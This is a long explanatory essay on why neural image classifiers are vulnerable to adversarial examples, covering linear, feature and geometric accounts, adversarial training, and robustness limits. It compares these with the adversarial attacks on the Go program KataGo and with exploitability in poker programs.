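Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too simple. In their account, the networks behave almost like linear models, which are themselves vulnerable when they have enough inputs. Researchers had earlier suspected that the networks were too irregular, with answers that changed erratically between training examples.

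A linear model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an adversary may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. The score then rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d

where m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.05, the score of a model with 100 inputs rises by only 0.05. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the same calculation gives a rise of about 75, although no input has moved by more than 0.01.

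Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is about ε · m · √d, or 0.2. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under random noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change. Shrinking the weights as d grows could keep the effect of random noise constant, but the adversary's effect would still grow with √d.

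Designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear near each picture. In their fast gradient sign method, the adversary uses the gradient of the loss to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then changes every value by ε in that direction in a single step.

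"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) describes an attack that makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the classifier's error. The paper reports tests on handwritten digits in which each pixel changed by a quarter of the range from black to white. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

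Training the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same size left its error rate on attacked digits between 86% and 91%, while training it on attacked digits cut that rate to 17.9%. This supports the claim that the direction of the changes matters more than their size. But the linear account does little to explain what the weights respond to, or why a direction that causes errors in one network should cause them in another.

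### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pictures contain real evidence for the wrong label, in a form that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that

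E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust. A faint texture common in photographs of cats is as useful in training as a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

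To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. They assigned every class a single wrong label. If the label for dogs was "cat", for instance, they altered each dog picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". To a person, every picture in the altered collection looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

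The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. If it had learned only what people see in the training pictures, it would have labeled real dogs as cats and scored close to zero. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, accuracy was 64.4%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% on the first collection and 87.9% on the simplified ImageNet. Normal training gives more than 95% on both.

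This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar fragile features, so a change that manipulates those features can fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

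The experiment is strong evidence that fragile, useful features exist, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that behave like plain errors. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether the fragile features are useful outside labelled classification, in networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The fragile features were of little use in these networks, while the robust ones carried over well. On this view, the fragile features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to general facts about cats and dogs.

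### Features that share neurons

A newer account attributes the weakness to how a network stores features. A network can represent a feature, such as fur, as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. With 512 neurons, at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from any one picture, so the network can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that has to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers.

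Because the features overlap, each active feature slightly activates the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can learn a threshold that suppresses this interference, as long as its total stays small.

An adversary can get past the threshold by weakly activating many features whose interference adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that directions overlap by 0.04, that the threshold is 0.3, and that an ordinary picture activates ten features at strength 1. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total interference with "cat" is typically about 0.13, which is below the threshold. An adversary instead picks 100 features that overlap positively with "cat" and activates each at strength 0.1. The interference is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4, which is enough to activate "cat". The later layers receive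 this false signal, and the adversary can exploit interference there in the same way.

This is the same sum as in the linear account, but over features inside the network instead of pixels. It competes with the account by Ilyas and colleagues because it attributes the false signal to how the network stores its features, whereas they attribute it to patterns in real photographs of cats. Experiments with toy networks in 2022 had already shown that interference makes such attacks possible. The mislabelled pictures are harder to explain by interference. If they carried only one network's interference, a new network should have learned little about real cats from them, unless it packed its features in much the same way. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same network.

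### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put attack and defence into one formula. Let θ stand for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed changes:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of ℓ(m_θ(x + δ), y)]

In the inner part of the formula, the adversary finds the worst allowed change to a picture, and in the outer part the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change. The formula combines worst-case and average-case performance by taking the worst case around each picture and then averaging over all pictures.

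No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent, which takes several small fast gradient steps. After each step, it moves any input that has gone beyond the limit back to the nearest allowed value. With ten such steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as normal, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

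### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Networks trained in this way usually do worse on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting.

In a version of their example, each input has one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time and that small changes cannot reverse. It also has 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

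An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses that average, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues implies that, with these numbers, any classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this proof are not proper adversarial examples. When the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the adversary reverses the weak ones, all the evidence favours that class, so a classifier that chooses it is giving the most reasonable answer.

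*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real photographs differ from the example. In standard collections, pictures from different classes are too far apart for the allowed changes to make them overlap, so some function classifies them both accurately and robustly. The paper therefore calls the trade-off "not intrinsic" and looks for the cause in current training methods. Adversarial training also reduced the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is further evidence against a universal trade-off.

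For photographs, no one has found a training method that eliminates the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that comes with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Among networks trained to resist changes within the most common limits, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against a weaker kind of attack, it was 3.5 points. Only two of the adversarially trained networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The gap has narrowed over the years, so at least part of it seems to come from training methods.

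### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These can usually change each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, and each value in an ImageNet picture by at most 4/255. Scores measured with attacks are only upper limits on true robust accuracy, because other attacks might fool the model on more pictures.

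The two most robust networks in Bunzel's comparison use a method called MeanSparse. The comparison also includes the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues and a vision transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

| Network | Pictures | Limit on changes | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
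|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| MeanSparse | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a transformer score within two points of each other, and an adversary can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the images. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard had no models from after 2024.

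Larger models and datasets have improved robustness on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under attack, 11.4 points above the previous record. They limited the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

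The outlook for CIFAR-10 is worse. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and extrapolating them suggests that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure means little because it is based on extrapolating a billionfold beyond anything they trained, but the result is strong evidence that scaling up 2024 methods would not be enough.

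Human accuracy on the attacked pictures is also about 90%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the others right, the three averaged 90.46% overall. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three people and the attack targeted the network, not them.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had either left no recognisable object or made the picture seem to show something else. Critics had found the same problem in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, and here it appears in real test data. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Errors in the test therefore account for some of the missing 25 points, but most of the gap between the network and people remains.

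A network with high robust accuracy can still classify pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 pictures to which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers gave different labels with high confidence. A search program adjusted an image generator's inputs until, for example, one classifier labeled the picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

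Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair matches a person's choice, the other does not. A classifier with human-like judgement would have done clearly better than the rest, but none of the four did. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

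### How far the comparison with Go holds

The limit on changes to a picture is meant to keep the right answer the same, but it sometimes fails, as the invalid pictures show. A Go adversary has no such limit and can play any legal move, however strange the resulting position. The rules decide who has won, so no one can dismiss a loss as an invalid test.

The linear account does not carry over well to Go. It depends on changing thousands of inputs by a tiny amount each, but a point on a Go board is either empty or occupied, and KataGo's evaluation can change completely when a single stone closes a ring. The account by Ilyas and colleagues fits better because, if David Wu is right, KataGo's running total of liberties is a useful but fragile feature. In Go, however, people can see the pattern that causes the error.

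Image attacks usually follow the network's gradients, whereas the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained used only KataGo's outputs. Some image attacks also need only the classifier's outputs, including Reznik and colleagues' attack and one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so this difference is less important than it seems.

The amount of computation needed to find an attack matters more. Attacking one picture takes only a few gradient steps, so adversarial training can generate new attacks on every picture as the network changes. By contrast, Tseng and colleagues needed hundreds of GPU days, on average, for each adversary in their nine-round experiment. This difference is probably much of the reason that robust image classifiers keep most of their accuracy under new attacks of the same size, while defended versions of KataGo keep losing to new adversaries. The image classifiers also have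 an easier task, since they only have to withstand small changes.

No person could work out by hand how to alter 150,000 numbers, so fooling an image classifier requires a computer and, usually, access to a similar network. A person can learn the cyclic attack on KataGo and carry it out unaided. But that attack takes far longer, and KataGo has many moves in which it could still save its stones, whereas a classifier produces only one output.

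Attacks transfer between models in both image classification and Go, but not equally well. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with digits, adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original one 40.9% of the time. The cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo without further training. Kellin Pelrine did better playing the attack himself because a person can adapt the plan to the opponent. Image classifiers probably share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile features from similar photographs, whereas Go programs more likely share theirs because large loops are rare in normal games.

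## The two-spheres problem and the argument from high dimension

No one can say exactly which altered photographs still show a cat, or how often a classifier would fail on all possible photographs of cats. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided both problems by inventing a task with an exact answer. A network receives a point in n-dimensional space and has to tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

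A few lines of ordinary code can do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre, but the network has to learn the rule from examples. In the main experiments n was 500, so each input was a list of 500 numbers.

### No errors in 20 million tests

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate on each sphere was probably below 3 in 10 million.

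Next they searched for errors on the inner sphere using projected gradient descent from random starting points, moving the point back to a distance of 1 from the centre after every step. Every point they tried was therefore on the inner sphere and could have come up in the random test. On average, they found an error only 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair in a sample of 10,000 was 1.25 apart.

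The search found no errors when n was below 100, although a failed search does not prove that there were none.

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it computes

a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + a₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total is more than 1. It is right on every point only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, yet they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

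Errors in the coefficients cancel out on typical points. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 axes, so its total is close to the average coefficient. If that average is 0.8, the total is about 0.8 for the inner sphere and 1.35 for the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly. But if one coefficient is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere that lies along that axis has a total of 1.2, and the network misclassifies it. An adversary can move a typical point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

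With unlimited training points, this network learned a perfect solution. In another test, the researchers started it at a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could again find errors, so training had improved the network's average performance while making its worst case worse.

### Why rare errors lie close to typical points

Gilmer and colleagues explain the short distances with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how small the boundary of a shape can be for its size. On a flat surface, a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut.

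Suppose a network gets a fraction m of the inner sphere wrong. The argument that these errors must be close to most points has four steps:

1. Of all sets that cover a fraction m of the sphere, a cap is the furthest from a random point on average. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer.
2. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
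3. Measure height along the axis through the middle of the cap. The cap covers a fraction m of the sphere, so it must begin at a height of about z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability m.
4. A random point has a height close to 0, so its distance from the cap is about z/√n on average.

If n is 500 and m is one in a million, z is about 4.75 and √n is about 22.4. The average distance to an error is then at most about 0.21, compared with 1.41 between two random points. Reducing the error rate increases this limit very slowly:

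| Error rate | z | Greatest average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 0.31 |

The published theorem is slightly looser. For any model that is right on at least half of the inner sphere, it bounds the average distance by an unspecified constant times z/√n. The proof sketch contains an extra factor of √2, but the distances the researchers measured to simulated caps closely matched z/√n.

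They also compared three kinds of network against this limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. At error rates high enough to measure, the errors of all three were almost as far from typical points as the geometry allows. The networks were vulnerable on this task simply because they made some errors, and a different design with the same error rate could have done little better.

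### What the general theorems assume

Three other papers from 2018 extend the argument beyond spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers any distribution with concentration of measure, which means that almost all inputs lie close to any set containing at least half of them. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from such a set. The paper proves that if a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

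To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. By concentration, at most a fraction α(b) of all inputs could be further than b from this half. But the errors are all further than b from it, and they make up more than α(b) of the inputs, which is a contradiction.

This theorem requires a classifier that makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, need no errors, but they assume that each class of pictures is spread widely over the space of all possible pictures. With every pixel value between 0 and 1, that space is a cube with n dimensions. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 would mean an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, the share of the class that it either mislabels or would relabel after a change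 of length ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem in this form, correcting a misprint in the original. If U and ε are both 1, the share is above 99%. In the cube for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, two random points are about 158 apart, so a change of length 1 is tiny. But the theorem counts every change of label, including correct ones. A perfect classifier can satisfy it if the pictures really are close to another class, in which case a person would also label the altered pictures differently.

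*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function produces every picture from a list of random numbers. If the list is long and the function is smooth enough, small changes can alter the label that any classifier gives to most pictures. The result would also apply to human vision, so if people resist small changes, no such function produces natural images.

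Fawzi and colleagues also compared their limit with real networks. For an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated that changes of 10% of an image's length would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. An ordinary network needed changes of only about 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one about 0.2%. The limit therefore doesn't explain most of the weakness in these networks.

### Why robust learning can need more data

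Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, and a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. Each point has random noise in every coordinate, with a standard deviation σ proportional to n^(1/4).

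A simple learner can estimate θ by reversing the signs of the examples from the second class and averaging all N examples. The estimate has noise of about σ/√N in each coordinate. On an ordinary input this noise mostly cancels, and one example is enough for 99% accuracy.

An adversary who can change every coordinate by ε chooses the direction of each change so that the effects of the leftover noise add up. Their total is about ε · n · σ/√N, while the signal is about n. The signal stays larger only if N exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√n. For a fixed ε, an input with 100 times as many coordinates therefore requires about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

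Their experiments suggest that photographs pose a similar problem. Even under attack, one adversarially trained network classified its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, but it got only 47% of new pictures right. Without an attack, it got about 87% of new pictures right. The later gains on ImageNet from training on more than a billion images also fit this explanation.

The extra data is not always necessary. If every coordinate is either −1 or 1, a classifier can remove any small change by rounding each altered value to the nearer of the two. One example is again enough, even under attack.

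### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, the most that its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If a model with p parameters fits N examples so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

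L ≥ √(N · n / p)

For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 values each, a model with 50,000 parameters would have an L of at least about 55. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Memorising the labels takes roughly one parameter per picture, but memorising them smoothly takes about 3,072 times as many, or roughly one for each value in each picture.

The proof again uses isoperimetry. In a concentrated space, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can match random noise only by chance. The probability that any one function does so shrinks exponentially with N · n / L². A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p has to be at least about N · n / L² for one of them to match the noise.

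Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of concentration is enough and extends the law to models with several outputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption altogether, but the result is much weaker. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one resulting limit for general data grows only as N^(1/n), which is about 1.004 in the example above and so barely constrains the model.

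The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for smoothness, so a model with enough parameters may still be fragile. It applies only to models that fit noise in their training labels.

### Why real images may escape the argument

Natural images are far from evenly spread over the cube, since almost every point in it looks like static. To show why this matters, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions, but the best possible robustness stays the same once the adversarial changes are scaled to match. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the dimension, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

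The limit for spheres doesn't apply to pictures of digits either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of digit pictures and was, on average, 6.59 away from a typical picture. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Its errors could therefore have been much further from typical pictures without becoming rarer, and adversarial training does increase the distance.

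*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. They estimated the volume of each class as e^(−λn) and found that λ was well above zero and rose with resolution. For seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ was 2.91 and n was 27,648, which makes U at least e^80,000. The guarantee by Shafahi and colleagues is then 1 minus an enormous number, so it rules nothing out. The volume estimates are rough because they rely on many altered copies of a few hundred pictures per class, but the guarantee would still rule nothing out if λ were far smaller.

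Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, many with defences, on pictures of different sizes and found that larger pictures were easier to attack. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust networks 90% of the time. As pictures grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about six for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

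Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that does not require the pictures themselves to be spread out. They measured the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the dimension of the set of real pictures in a class was about ten by the same measure. A set that extends in almost every dimension is close to every picture, including pictures of dogs.

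Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's sets had about 250. This is a correlation, so the lower dimension could be a result of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. The account explains how real images can satisfy the conditions for a robust classifier while ordinary training still produces a fragile one. Training examples constrain the network's output near real pictures, but the network can still classify most of the remaining static as a cat.

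A model can also escape the limit if its error rate is low enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their result no longer guarantees nearby errors if the error rate shrinks exponentially as n grows. Random testing could never confirm such a rate, but a model that learns the exact rule makes no errors, and the simpler spheres network learned that rule with unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the spheres task robustly by another method. It links points whose distance is below a threshold slightly over 1.41, which connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

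### Rare positions in Go

Go positions are discrete, so an opponent cannot change one by a tiny amount. The closest equivalent is the number of the board's 361 points that differ between two positions. Mahloujifar and colleagues' results cover this measure if the contents of each point are independent of the others. If one position in a million were an error, their formula would guarantee only that half of all positions could be turned into errors by changing about 72 points or fewer, and 72 points is a fifth of the board, too many to count as a small change.

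The assumption of independence also fails, because players place stones in response to earlier moves. A single stone that closes a ring can mislead KataGo, whereas the theorem guarantees only that some much larger change will. KataGo's weakness therefore needs a more specific explanation than the number of points on the board.

The experiment with spheres is still relevant to Go, where an opponent can reach a rare error by steering the game towards it. Suppose the program reaches a losing position only if its opponent makes 20 particular choices, and ordinary players make each of them half the time. The position then comes up in about one game in a million. An opponent who knows the choices can make all 20 in every game, as long as the program keeps giving the expected replies.

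A Go program's error matters only if an opponent can reach it against the program's own replies. In the spheres task the adversary controls the entire change to the input, but a Go program makes half the moves and could avoid a position it misjudges. It could even do so by luck, as an early KataGo network did with its needless defensive moves. High dimension alone therefore can't prove that a Go program is exploitable.

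## Poker and small-board Go, where distance from perfect play can be measured

On a full-size Go board, no one can calculate how far KataGo is from perfect play. In the simplest form of poker that people play competitively, a computer can calculate a program's exploitability exactly, and in some Go positions a solver can prove which moves win. Researchers can use these cases to directly test the argument that self-play should remove a program's weaknesses.

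### Why self-play should work, and how it can cycle

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, so the strategy's exploitability is zero. If a program kept training until no strategy could beat it, it would have reached an equilibrium.

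Training may never reach perfect play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always throws rock, and each round of training replaces it with the best reply to its latest version. The next versions throw paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, even though each one always beats the one before it and so appears to be an improvement.

A method called fictitious play avoids this by replying to the average of all earlier versions. If the first version again plays rock, the best reply is paper, which is also the best reply to an even mix of rock and paper. If ties go to the next sign in the cycle, the first nine versions are one rock, two papers, three scissors and three more rocks. A best reply to their average wins only a ninth of a point per round, and the average gradually approaches an equal mix of the three signs. Mathematicians have proved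 that the average converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player game of this kind if each step finds an exact best reply.

Self-play in Go improves the network a little at a time rather than finding exact best replies. A program that never sets traps with large loops can therefore stop improving while it still has a serious weakness, without ever cycling through strategies.

### Do games become more transitive with skill?

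Cycles might matter less among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at each skill level. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the best play, where a better player beats a worse one almost regardless of style.

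"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part of the top exists. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through their moves while either side can still win. Then 2^n strategies can each signal an identification number and then win or lose on purpose, according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all the strategies. For Go, n is at least 1,000.

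The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs with different depths and random seeds. They found the predicted shape in every real game they tested, though they tested Go only on very small boards, such as 3 by 3. Games between people show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), which covers Chinese chess, both found the most cycles at middle ratings.

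The attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with the strict version of this picture, in which strategies form layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must then lie within a single layer. KataGo, amateurs and the adversary form a cycle, so all three would belong to one layer spanning nearly the whole range of human skill. Wang and colleagues cite the spinning-top paper as a reason to expect mostly transitive results from a program as strong as KataGo, but report finding the opposite.

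The looser version may still be true of players who try to play well in general. Ordinary search programs and people on a game server seldom specialise in beating one opponent, so samples of their games would probably not include an adversary like this one. Czarnecki and colleagues had themselves warned that a learning algorithm can find very weak strategies that beat a chosen set of opponents.

They propose training against a population of varied strategies. In their experiments, small populations cycled through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every game. The critical size depends on how many strategies share a layer, and no one can count them without exploring the whole game. If KataGo shares a layer with a program that loses to beginners, the population might have to be enormous.

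A program can play well on average without training against a population of opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game only against its current version. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A person has some chance to find a weakness in a 256-game match, but far less than an adversary has in a million training games.

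### Regret minimisation and Cepheus

Unlike Go, poker has hidden information. A player who bets only with good cards reveals them, and one who bluffs too often loses money to opponents who call. A good strategy has to mix its actions at the right frequencies, and the value of betting with a strong hand depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak one. For this reason, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the kind of search AlphaZero uses "cannot minimize exploitability" in games like poker.

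Counterfactual regret minimisation is a form of self-play designed for such games. At every decision point, the program keeps a running total R(a) for each action a. The total measures regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the program's current mix of actions. The program weights each amount by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point. It then sets the next probability of each action to

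p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b

Suppose a player facing a bet folds, calls and raises a third of the time each. Against the opponent's current strategy, folding would earn 0 chips from here, calling 1 and raising −2. The mix earns −1/3 of a chip on average, so the regrets are 1/3 for folding, 4/3 for calling and −5/3 for raising. If this is the first update, the player will then fold 20% of the time, call 80% and never raise. The opponent updates in the same way, the values change, and the process repeats.

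Low regret guarantees low exploitability. Suppose that, over all rounds so far, neither player could have earned more than ε extra per game by using one fixed strategy throughout. A best reply to player 2's average strategy then earns at most ε more per game than player 1 actually earned, and the same holds with the players reversed. Because one player's winnings are the other's losses, the actual earnings cancel when the two bounds are added, so the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 2ε. The method guarantees that ε shrinks towards zero.

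The weighting leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a decision point, so the program keeps learning what to do in situations its own strategy avoids. KataGo, by contrast, learns mainly from positions it reaches in self-play.

In 2015, a program called Cepheus used a faster version of this method to come close to perfect play in two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. Cepheus's exploitability was 0.986 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of the larger forced bet) per hand, so a perfect opponent would win about one big blind every 1,000 hands. Polaris, which had beaten professionals at the same game in 2008, was exploitable for hundreds of milli-big-blinds per hand.

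### Strong no-limit programs that lose more than folding

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in the main annual computer competition has more than 10^160 decision points. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the closest one in the smaller game.

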